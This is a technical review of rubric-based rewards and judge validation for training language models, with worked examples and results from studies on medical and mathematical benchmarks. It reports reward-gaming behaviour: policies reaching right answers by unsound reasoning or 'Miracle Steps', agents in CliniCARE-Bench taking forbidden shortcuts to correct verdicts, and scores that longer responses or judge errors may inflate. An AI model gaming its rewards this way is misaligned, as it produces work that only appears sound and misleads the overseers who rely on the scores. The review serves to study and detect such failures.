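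All these checks depend on translating sentences into formulas. In the method from Ali and colleagues, the policy translates the clues itself, so Z3 could accept a step that is valid only for a mistranslated puzzle. The program checks that the translated clues lead to a unique answer, but a wrong translation can pass that test. *SymStep* (2026) describes the translation as difficult even for capable models. A method that required a complete Z3 program for each puzzle solved none of the 14 in its test.

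In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) checked 386 derivations written by people, using OpenAI's o3-mini to translate the steps. They first tested each step against only the premises and earlier steps that its writer had cited, and 230 steps failed. Of these, 191 did follow from the full set of premises, so the claim was supported but the writer hadn't cited everything it depended on. They attributed the remaining 39 failures to human reasoning in 21 cases, the translation in 11 and errors in the dataset in 7. They also examined 50 steps that had passed and found four with unfaithful translations.

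### Combining the criteria

Three answers to the ball problem show how far a rubric score can differ from an outcome reward. Answer A derives 2/5 properly. Answer B is "2 of the 5 balls are blue, so 2/5". Answer C correctly calculates 3/10 and 1/10 and adds them to get 8/20, but simplifies this to 4/5. The four criteria have equal weight.

| Answer | Outcome reward | Criteria met | Rubric score |
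|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0/4 | 0.00 |
| C | 0 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

B is a false positive, a solution with the right answer but unsound reasoning. The outcome reward gives it the same score as A, while the rubric scores it well below C. Checking whether each claim is true would miss the problem, because 2 of the 5 balls are blue and the chance of a match is 2/5. C's only error is in its last step, so it gets three out of four under all of the conventions above.

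Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a judge checks each criterion separately, and a program calculates the weighted fraction of criteria met. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. C's explicit score is 0.75 if the judge decides every criterion correctly. Its implicit score depends on whether the judge treats it as a good solution with a small slip or as a wrong answer.

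Scores also depend on how points are added up and how each criterion is judged. *CLR-voyance* allows criteria with negative points but raises any total below zero to zero, so an answer with one serious error can get the same reward as an answer with several. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, shows its judge one criterion at a time and tells it that sounding coherent isn't enough to satisfy a criterion about logic.

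In the main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their main baseline, the same judge rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Implicit aggregation beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, as the ICLR 2026 version of the paper states. Some of the HealthBench gain could reflect GPT-4o-mini's scoring biases, because it provided both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing because that benchmark has an answer key.

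A further experiment on HealthBench suggests that the rubric accounts for only part of the improvement. A policy trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and replacing that answer with a rubric derived from it raised the score to the 35.9% mentioned earlier. The reference answer alone thus produced about two-thirds of the gain. The importance labels didn't help. In another set of runs, removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

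In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues report that rubric-based rewards can improve performance on tasks outside the material used to write the rubrics. They based their criteria on about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, which the judge could consult but the policy could not. The trained policy improved on GSM8K, MATH and two versions of GPQA.

### Criteria that depend on one another

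A weighted fraction treats every criterion as independent. In the solution that reached 7/20, step 4 added the two chances correctly, but one of them was wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, argue that a response shouldn't get full credit for a criterion like this if it has failed a prerequisite. They apply the same reasoning to penalties. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical caution should apply only if the response gives medical advice.

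Their method, GEAR, has a language model map the dependencies in each rubric before training. It then discounts the judge's score for a criterion, p, according to how well the response meets each prerequisite j:

q = p × Π (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the prerequisite's own discounted score, and λⱼ is the share of credit that remains if the response fails the prerequisite completely. The researchers set λⱼ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies.

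The solution that reached 7/20 meets every criterion except the one about two reds, so its plain score is 3/4. If the criterion about adding depends weakly on the two chances, it keeps 0.6 of its credit and the total becomes 2.6/4, or 0.65. Hard gating, which removes all the credit when a prerequisite fails, gives 2/4. The plain score matches the result of carrying the error forward, and hard gating matches the result of asking whether each claim is true. The calculation for two blues keeps its credit under all three methods because it doesn't depend on the mistake.

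Lv and colleagues compared the three rules on medical, writing and legal tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, the average score was 66.4 for the plain fraction, 64.0 for hard gating and 72.6 for the partial discount. Hard gating probably did worst because judges make mistakes, and one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes valid credit for the criteria that depend on it. The results were similar for a Llama model.

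Developers can get some of this benefit just by writing the conditions into the criteria, which raised the plain fraction's average across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Either method needs a correct list of dependencies. Human reviewers accepted 91.7% of a sample of 180 dependencies that the language model had identified, but they didn't look for any it had missed. GEAR also can't represent alternatives, where meeting either of two criteria should be enough, and a rubric may need these when a problem has several valid methods.

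## How a rubric and its judge are validated

Before training on rubric scores, a developer needs to know whether the scores are reliable and valid. Scores are reliable if another grader, or the same grader on another day, would give the same ones. They are valid if they measure the quality of the reasoning. A program that scored solutions by counting their words would be perfectly reliable, but word count is a poor measure of reasoning. Reliability is easier to test because it only requires grading the same work twice.

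### Measuring agreement

Suppose two graders check the same 100 criteria. Both pass the same 94. They disagree on the other six, each passing three that the other fails, so they never agree on a failure.

Raw agreement is the share of identical verdicts, here 94%. But each grader marked 97 criteria met, and two graders who picked their 97 at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

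κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader marks "met". In the example, pₑ is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) / 0.0582, about −0.03. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement, pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of criteria marked met. Here pₑ is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0582, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.0582) / 0.9418, or about 0.94. As verdicts become more lopsided, this estimate shrinks, whereas kappa's grows.

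Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. The F1 for "met" is twice the number of criteria that both graders marked met, divided by the total number of times the two graders used that verdict, which gives 188/194, or 0.97. The F1 for "not met" is 0/6, or 0, so macro-F1 is 0.48.

The table compares this example with one in which the graders both pass 47 criteria, both fail 47 and split on six in the same way.

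| Measure | Both pass 94, both fail none | Both pass 47, both fail 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

In the lopsided example, the graders pass nearly everything but never agree on a failure. AC1 is high because they agree on the passes, while kappa and macro-F1 are low because they disagree on the failures. Agreement on failures matters more if the rubric is meant to catch bad reasoning.

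*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics for use in Japan. Two physicians independently reviewed each criterion. Raw agreement was 93.7%, but kappa was close to zero. Hisada and colleagues attribute the low kappa to most verdicts being the same, and they treat the high agreement as a sign that the criteria were good rather than that the reviewers were reliable.

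Both physicians approved 955 of the 1,020 criteria, and at least one objected to each of the other 65. Raw agreement of 93.7% implies that they both objected to only about one of those 65. Chance alone would produce roughly one overlap if each physician objected to about half of them. Most criteria therefore looked acceptable to two physicians, but an objection from one physician is almost no help in predicting whether another would object too.

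The physicians also judged whether a model's responses met the criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared items, with a kappa of 0.51. Their raw agreement was much lower than when they reviewed the criteria, but their kappa was much higher.

### Testing a judge against physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has become a common reference point for automated judges of medical responses. Physicians wrote its criteria and gave each one points, positive for something a response should include and negative for an error or a safety risk. An automated grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, one at a time. The response's score is its total points divided by the most it could earn from the positive criteria. OpenAI tested the grader by using macro-F1 to measure how well its verdicts matched those of physicians.

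*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) shows why raw agreement would have been misleading. Ren needed a judge to evaluate an app that answers medical questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, and compared five models' verdicts with physicians' verdicts on 6,853 HealthBench items. The table gives the percentage of each model's verdicts that matched the physicians', on items where the physicians agreed with one another. The last column averages the two before it.

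| Judge | All items | Physicians said met | Physicians said not met | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2 | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7 | 96.3 | 44.6 | 70.5 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4 | 92.9 | 55.3 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1 | 80.7 | 69.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 81.9 | 76.0 |

Three of the five judges agreed with the physicians less often than a rule that marks every criterion as met. Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement but passed 55% of the criteria that the physicians marked as unmet. GPT-5 had the lowest overall agreement but was the best at identifying unmet criteria.

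Ren chose gpt-oss-120b as the judge, partly because anyone can run it and partly because it marked criteria met almost as often as the physicians did. The second reason is weak on its own, since a judge that marked criteria at random could match the physicians' rate. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 did equally well when averaged over the two kinds of verdict, met and not met, so the choice depends on which mistakes do more harm. In training, a lenient judge rewards the policy for criteria it hasn't met. A strict judge may do less harm if it is equally strict with every rollout, because GRPO only compares rollouts with one another.

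Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *ClinConsensus*. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. A pilot had shown that most cases needed 28 to 32. Two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 (mostly residents) and one of 45 (mostly more senior), each graded 11 models' responses to 250 of the cases, giving 82,500 verdicts per group.

Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.77, ranging from 0.71 on responses from Kimi K2.5 to 0.84 on those from DeepSeek V3.2. Physicians often disagreed about responses that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Agreement therefore depends on the responses as well as the graders, and a judge tested on one model's output may do worse on another's.

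The researchers then compared three judges with the two groups of physicians. GPT-5.1 reached an average macro-F1 of 0.759 against the two groups, and Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, reached 0.777. Training Qwen3-8B on physicians' verdicts raised this to 0.826. GPT-5.1 was too strict. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

The trained judge agreed with each group of physicians more than the groups agreed with each other. But it was trained on 12 other models' responses, apparently to the same 250 cases, so it may have learned how these physicians read these particular criteria. The result shows that the judge can grade new responses, but not necessarily that it can apply new rubrics.

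Hisada and colleagues also found that judges outscored physicians. They tested nine judge configurations on 997 physician verdicts that the research team had then settled. The judges' F1 ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.756 between individual physicians. This comparison favors the judges, because settling the verdicts had removed much of the physicians' inconsistency from the reference. A fairer test would also compare each physician with the settled verdicts. Even the best judge's score for a case was off by an average of 0.144 on a scale from 0 to 1.

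More deliberation by the judge did not help in these tests. Qwen3.8-27B agreed most with the physicians when its extended reasoning was off. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, the official HealthBench prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, gave a macro-F1 of 0.619 on a sample of HealthBench items, 0.062 lower than asking for the verdict directly. This comparison was exploratory.

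*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as judges. Studies that checked the judge against experts often found moderate to strong agreement, but it varied substantially between tasks. The results are hard to compare because the studies used many different measures, including raw agreement, kappa and correlation. As the lopsided example shows, verdicts that look excellent by one measure can look worthless by another.

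### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Human verdicts are expensive, so it is tempting to check a judge against itself or against other models.

Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, had four models grade 122 short case summaries written by medical students. The rubric included factual accuracy, precise clinical language and how well the student narrowed down the possible diagnoses. Each model graded every summary five times under each of four prompts, with its randomness setting at zero.

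With the plainest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave nearly identical scores from run to run but matched the experts' scores only 59% of the time. Adding graded examples with explanations raised this to 71%. With the same examples, Mistral Large was less consistent but matched the experts 77% of the time. These are older models, but consistent scores don't guarantee accurate ones in newer models either.

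The study also shows how the choice of statistic can make a judge look better. Most of the summaries were factually accurate, which can make kappa misleadingly low, so Stadler and colleagues used AC1 for the yes-or-no criteria. For the criteria with three levels, they used AC2, a related measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Mistral Large averaged 0.85 on these measures, which is higher than the 77% of scores that matched, even though the measures are supposed to correct for lucky agreement.

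Two judges can each be consistent and still disagree. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o used the same rubric to grade four models' answers to 40 cases about blood-vessel treatment. Their intraclass correlation was 0.153, where 1 means perfect agreement. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers.

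The judges differed most on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received 431 out of 480 points from Claude but 273 from GPT-4o. In 15 of its answers, Gemini discussed the wrong patient. Claude tended to give these answers partial credit if the reasoning was clinically sophisticated, while GPT-4o gave them almost none. Dinc and Ardic identified these patterns only after seeing the scores, and no human graded the answers, so the study can't establish which judge was more accurate. Still, a high mark for advice about a different patient is hard to defend. Each judge ranked the other model above itself, so neither favored its own answers.

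The disagreement here was useful because it pointed to a question the rubric had apparently left open. A developer might therefore rewrite the criteria on which judges disagree most. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested this with five judges from three companies, on news summaries, HealthBench conversations and casual dialogue. An editor model saw the judges' conflicting verdicts and their reasons, then rewrote the most contested criteria. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria chosen at random.

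On the news summaries, the procedure raised Krippendorff's alpha, a kappa-like measure of agreement among several graders, by 0.069. Rewriting random criteria produced almost none of this gain, so it came mainly from targeting the contested ones. But the judges' rank correlation with human experts barely changed (−0.007). On HealthBench, the judges did not agree more with one another, and their macro-F1 against physicians fell by 0.023, though this drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

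One likely explanation is that the editor never saw any human verdicts. It could settle an ambiguous criterion by choosing one reading, but it couldn't know which reading people would choose. The three Claude judges also agreed more often than three small judges from different companies did. This may partly reflect differences in size, but it suggests that three related judges shouldn't count as three independent opinions.

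Discarding contested criteria may work better than rewriting them. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites CalibratedRubric, a method that removes criteria on which judges disagree and that raised agreement with human labels on another benchmark. But this could remove the most important criteria, since they may also be the hardest to judge. For example, checking whether a solution justifies adding two cases takes more judgement than checking whether it states 3/10.

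### Reviewing the criteria

Even a perfect judge gives wrong scores if the criteria are wrong. Experts can check the criteria by asking whether each one is correct, relevant and necessary, and whether any are missing.

HealthBench shows that rubrics need validation even when physicians write them. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues fixed during quality control came from the original criteria rather than from translation or differences between countries. One criterion deducted 8 points for first aid that a response should recommend. In another case, the rubric added 7 points for advising the patient to stop a medication and subtracted 10 for the same advice. Several physicians had contributed criteria to that rubric without reconciling them.

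Other criteria were valid only in the country they were written for. The rubric for a Brazilian Portuguese conversation about acute chest pain required the response to give a Brazilian emergency number. After a plain translation into Japanese, none of 54 responses met this criterion, although most correctly told the user to call 119, the Japanese number. With the rubric adapted for Japan, 48 of the 54 met it. The score of one response from Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84 with no change to its text.

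Rankings of whole models can hide such errors. The translated and adapted rubrics ranked 18 models in much the same order (rank correlation 0.82). But when the conversation and response were identical in both versions, the judge changed its verdict on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording differed. In training, errors that average out in a ranking can still push the policy in the wrong direction on individual prompts.

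Some of the changes were noise, since 7.3% of the judge's verdicts changed when it regraded the same responses on the same criteria. At that rate, if the changes were independent, regrading with a four-criterion rubric like the one for the ball problem would change at least one verdict about 26% of the time.

In the Japanese project, a model with web search drafted the changes, citing its sources, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Hisada and colleagues observe that the model mostly added detail, while the physicians removed criteria, split them and changed their points. But the drafting prompt had forbidden the model to do those three things, so the pattern may reflect the instructions more than the model's ability.

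In *MedRealMM*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a similar process for 5,620 online medical consultations. A model drafted each rubric from the conversation and the real physician's reply. Physicians then listed missing criteria and wrong weights, and a model revised the rubric, repeating these steps until the physicians had no more comments. Their approval is good evidence for the individual criteria but weaker evidence for the total score, because sensible criteria can still reward the wrong balance of qualities.

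### Planted errors and known cases

A more direct test is to add an error to a correct solution and see whether its score falls. In the ball problem, a tester could change the chance of two blues in the draw-by-draw solution from 1/10 to 2/10 and carry the mistake through to a final answer of 1/2. The solution should then fail the criterion about two blues and still pass the other three. If the score doesn't change, the judge has missed the error. If the solution fails all four criteria, the judge is probably reacting to the wrong final answer instead of checking each step.

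The test also needs harmless changes, such as rewording a sentence or using another valid method, which should not change the score. Otherwise a judge that marked down every altered solution would look excellent. The tester can also insert a false statement that no criterion covers, for example that there are 12 ways to choose two balls from five. Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would still give this solution 4/4, revealing a gap in the rubric. Comparing a judge with physicians on a fixed list of criteria can't find such gaps. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that their judge test doesn't cover unanticipated false claims or the reasoning behind a response.

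PRMBench, released in 2025, applies this idea to models that grade steps. It plants particular kinds of error in correct mathematical solutions, such as circular reasoning or a missing condition, and checks whether the grader notices. ProcessBench instead uses errors that models made naturally. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, and the grader has to identify that step or report that there is no error. Its score combines two accuracies:

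F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the accuracy on solutions with an error and b is the accuracy on solutions without one. With accuracies of 60% and 90%, the score is 72%. A grader that never finds an error has a = 0 and scores 0, however many correct solutions it recognises. This avoids the problem in Ren's comparison, where always answering "met" gave 85% agreement.

Planted errors are easy to produce, and the tester knows exactly what is wrong, but they may be cruder than the errors a policy makes. Natural errors are more realistic but need human labels. Both benchmarks use mathematics, and similar ones exist for medicine. All of them test whether a grader can recognise a bad step, which a rubric-based judge also has to do, but not whether a particular rubric lists the right criteria.

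Another approach is to grade work whose quality is already known. RubricBench comes close to this by using deliberately misleading pairs, so the large advantage of human-written rubrics there is evidence of validity as well as agreement.

The results are harder to interpret when physicians supply the good examples. Zheng and colleagues had physicians from leading Chinese hospitals answer 285 of their cases, and other physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. The 11 models scored between 39.6% and 52.1% on the full benchmark, even though their judge, GPT-5.1, was stricter than the physicians. The models may have given better answers, or the rubrics may reward thoroughness while physicians leave out things they consider obvious or unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues use the physicians' average as a threshold for adequate coverage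 but caution that it isn't a standard of clinical safety.

Zhou and colleagues found, in contrast, that the physicians' real replies scored higher overall than those of the best models. Some models satisfied at least as many positive criteria as the physicians, but they also triggered more negative ones, which cover unsafe or unsupported statements. A rubric with only positive criteria would have missed this difference. The comparison somewhat favors the physicians, however, because the model that drafted each rubric had seen the physician's reply. Reviewers removed criteria that were too specific to that reply, but some advantage may remain.

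*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether grading the process finds problems that grading the answer misses. AI agents searched hospital records to answer questions such as whether staff had followed a protocol. A group of models determined the correct verdict for each of 750 cases, and clinicians reviewed a subset without seeing the models' verdicts. A rubric listed what the agent must do and which shortcuts it must not take.

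The 16 systems gave the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Counting only correct verdicts reached without any forbidden shortcut lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and changed the systems' ranking. For the worst-affected system, about one in five correct verdicts involved a forbidden shortcut. Some drop was almost inevitable, because the stricter measure can only remove correct verdicts. The result depends on how accurately the judge detects shortcuts, since wrongly flagging them would also lower accuracy.

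Rubrics used for training have generally been tested less directly. Xie and colleagues checked whether their criteria were mathematically valid and whether the judge attached them to the right steps. Jia and colleagues had two graduate students rate a sample of rubrics. Neither check tests whether the score falls when a sound solution is damaged. HealthBench's grader, ClinConsensus and JHealthBench-L were likewise validated mainly by agreement with physicians. Training papers can also report that the policy's accuracy improved, but in mathematics this mostly measures final answers.

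## Training a reward model on rubric scores

A judge that passes these tests can grade every rollout itself, as in most of the studies above. A developer can instead collect many of the judge's scores, train a smaller model to reproduce them, and use the smaller model's scores as the reward.

### Reasons to train a smaller model

Developers train a reward model on rubric scores mainly to save money. A training run of 200 steps with 512 responses per step needs more than 100,000 grades. Providers of commercial judge models charge for each grade, while a reward model with 4 billion parameters can run on the developer's own hardware.

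A developer also controls its own reward model. A company that sells access to a judge can update it, raise the price or withdraw it in the middle of a project. An update could change the reward for the same solution. A developer can freeze the weights of its own model and rerun an experiment with it a year later.

An open-weight judge, such as the Qwen3-32B model used in *Genesis*, offers the same control without extra training. But according to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), moderately sized models often struggle with complex instructions and structured output, so its method trains the judge first. Training also brought the Qwen3-8B judge in *ClinConsensus* closer to physicians' verdicts.

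A reward model trained on another model's scores also learns that model's mistakes. To limit this, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* has several models score each response and uses the median score for each criterion as the label. If three models score a criterion 0, 1 and 1, the label is 1. The median removes a mistake made by one model, but not one that most of them share. Human labels are another option. Chen and colleagues mention that the *AdvancedIF* project fine-tuned its rubric grader on them.

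### False positives and Miracle Steps

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang et al., 2025; ACL 2026) introduced the Rubric Reward Model (RRM), which was meant to reduce false positives such as answer B to the ball problem, where counting the blue balls led to 2/5.

The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on outcome rewards and had it answer 170 mathematics problems four times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the solutions and drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning had led to right answers. Four PhD students then checked the solutions by hand and refined the list into six categories.

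| Kind of false positive | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checks n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule true for all n | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, and x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the maximum area | 18 |
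| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes x = 1003 after some confused work that doesn't lead to it | 21 |

Answer B would be a numerical coincidence. Some kinds are more serious than others. Many teachers would forgive a solver who divided by x without comment, but a solution with a Miracle Step has no argument where it needs one.

To investigate Miracle Steps, Yuan and colleagues made the model answer problems without writing any reasoning, then checked whether its 64 most probable answers included the correct one. They did for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems on which the model had produced a Miracle Step, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive.

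Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model memorised some answers before this training and jumps to one when its derivation fails. Chance alone can't explain the results. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. But the model may be estimating the answer instead of remembering it. For an AIME problem with the answer 540, the model's candidate answers included 600, 900, 960, 1080 and 1200. The last two are too large to be AIME answers, which seems odd if the model had memorised the solution. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorisation is only a correlation, and their hand-checked sample contained just 21 Miracle Steps.

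Stronger models from 2025 also produced false positives. The researchers picked 32 questions on which the small model had reached the right answer only through unsound reasoning. Human annotators found false positives in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. Some of o4-mini's solutions were also too brief for the annotators to assess properly.

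### Building the Rubric Reward Model

The RRM takes a problem, its rubric and a complete solution, writes an analysis, and gives a score from 0 to 10. Yuan and colleagues call it process-oriented because the rubrics describe the reasoning, but it scores the whole solution, not individual steps.

The team built the reward model in three phases. In the first, Gemini wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem. The team instructed it to accept any valid method, describe actions that a grader could observe, and avoid vague words such as "rigor". The example rubric in the prompt, for a proof that four points form a square, gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for calculating the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion. A solver can work with sides or diagonals, but proving only that the four sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because a rhombus also has four equal sides. The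 team dropped problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the answer key. This avoided rubrics for problems Gemini couldn't solve, but it also means the method can't extend much beyond Gemini's ability.

In the second phase, Gemini scored solutions against the rubrics. Some solutions came from the small model and others from Gemini itself, which provided more good ones. The researchers balanced the sample so that every part of the scale was well represented.

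In the third phase, they trained another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate Gemini's analyses and scores, then used PPO with the reward

R = 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

If Gemini gave a solution 9 points and the RRM predicted 7, the reward was 0.8. The PPO stage brought the RRM's scores closer to Gemini's and made them vary less across repeated gradings of the same solution.

The RRM detected false positives with an F1 of 0.693, compared with 0.381 for ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, an existing process reward model, and 0.549 for a Qwen3-4B model prompted with the list of six kinds. Neither of the other models had a rubric for the specific problem, and the prompted model had no extra training for the task. The comparison therefore supports the RRM method as a whole but doesn't show which part of it helped.

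The F1 figure also depends on treating every score below 10 as a warning, a threshold the researchers chose because it gave the best result. False positives made up 98.2% of the solutions that the RRM scored 0 and 17.6% of those it gave full marks. The score is therefore informative, but a policy can still receive the maximum reward for unsound work.

### Results of training with it

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice, once with an outcome reward and once with the RRM's score, keeping the other settings the same. They measured Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts reaches the right answer, and Verified Pass@N, which also requires Gemini to rate the reasoning as sound.

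On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% for the outcome-trained policy and 62.6% for the rubric-trained one. The gap between the standard and verified measures was 31.2 points for the first policy and 21.3 for the second, so standard Pass@1024 must have been 57.9% and 83.9%. Of the 35.9-point gain in the verified measure, 26 points come from the higher standard score, which ignores the reasoning, and about 10 come from the narrower gap. Training on rubric scores thus mostly helped the policy find answers that the outcome-trained policy missed in 1,024 attempts.

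The verified measure requires Gemini to pass only one solution, so even rare grading mistakes matter. Gemini passed about 3% of the solutions that human annotators judged unsound. If a policy reached the right answer 30 times by unsound reasoning, and Gemini's mistakes were independent, Gemini would pass at least one of those solutions about 59% of the time. In the human-checked sample, Gemini made more of these mistakes on the outcome-trained policy's solutions, so they probably don't explain the rubric-trained policy's advantage.

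By Gemini's count, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, but outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118. The researchers think that longer derivations give the policy more chances to make harmless slips, and one of their examples fits this explanation. In that problem, a procedure reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six repetitions the point is at (−7, −1), and the solver has to find where it started.

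The outcome-trained policy treated each of the three operations as a full repetition, so it undid only two repetitions instead of six. Its answer of (−7, −1) was still right because every two repetitions return the point to its start. The rubric-trained policy noticed and proved this, which is enough to solve the problem. But while checking its work afterward, it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) for one point. Both solutions count as false positives, but the rubric-trained policy's is clearly better.

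The rubric-trained policy could also be writing longer responses because length itself raises the reward model's scores. Yuan and colleagues reject this explanation because longer responses were less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24). That is weak evidence, since harder problems tend to produce both longer responses and more mistakes.

### Gemini's part in the result

Gemini drafted the list of false positives, wrote the rubrics, supplied some of the training solutions, scored them, and verified the final results. A policy could therefore appear to improve by producing solutions that Gemini scores highly, even where Gemini is wrong. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that judges favor their own model family even on objective criteria, passing wrong answers at rates of up to 50%. Both policies here were Qwen models, but the RRM was trained on Gemini's scores, some of which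 were for Gemini's own solutions.

In one of several human checks, Yuan and colleagues reviewed 1,320 of Gemini's rubric scores and found 12 too high and 7 too low. This suggests that Gemini applied the rubrics accurately, but it doesn't test whether the rubrics used the right criteria.

They also compared Gemini's final verdicts with human verdicts on 859 solutions that had reached the right answer.

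| Human verdict | Gemini: sound | Gemini: false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 462 | 93 |
| False positive | 9 | 295 |

Gemini and the annotators agreed on 88.1% of the solutions, which gives a kappa of about 0.76. The paper's reported F1 of 0.90 measures how well Gemini recognised sound solutions. For detecting false positives, the F1 is 0.85. Gemini caught 295 of the 304 false positives but also flagged 93 solutions that the annotators accepted, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong. The paper's claim that Gemini wrongly flagged very few solutions doesn't fit these numbers.

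Gemini's grading does not seem to have favored the rubric-trained policy. Gemini wrongly flagged 17% of that policy's sound solutions and 16% of the outcome-trained policy's. It missed one false positive from the rubric-trained policy and eight from the outcome-trained policy.

The training results look more modest when measured with the same human labels. Annotators judged 152 of the outcome-trained policy's 403 correct answers unsound (37.7%), compared with 153 of 457 (33.5%) for the rubric-trained policy. This difference could easily be due to chance. The shares were even closer under Gemini's own verdicts, at 45.9% and 44.6%. The rubric-trained policy did produce more sound solutions, 304 compared with 251, mainly because it got more answers right.

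These figures are hard to reconcile with a 71% fall in Miracle Steps. The mix of errors may have changed more than their total, but the way the researchers counted errors probably also contributed to the discrepancy. They excluded every solution that Gemini had given full rubric marks, reasoning that a rubric reward can't fix an error the rubric doesn't catch. A policy trained to raise its rubric score is likely to have more full-mark solutions, so more of its remaining false positives would be excluded.

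The human checks also can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of using Gemini as the teacher. A reward model trained on scores Gemini gave without rubrics might have been just as good. Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation and say the comparison would cost too much, because it would need about 200 calls to Gemini per problem, for 10 solutions of 20 steps each. But the RRM scores whole solutions, so a fair comparison would need only about 10 calls per problem. Gemini had already scored each training solution once with a rubric, and scoring it again without one should cost about the same.

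In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrong solutions from one field, along with the correct answers, and had it compile a list of about 250 typical errors. The same model then judged new solutions with and without the list. When it had the list, it marked a solution wrong if any listed error applied. The list raised its accuracy by up to 11.6%.

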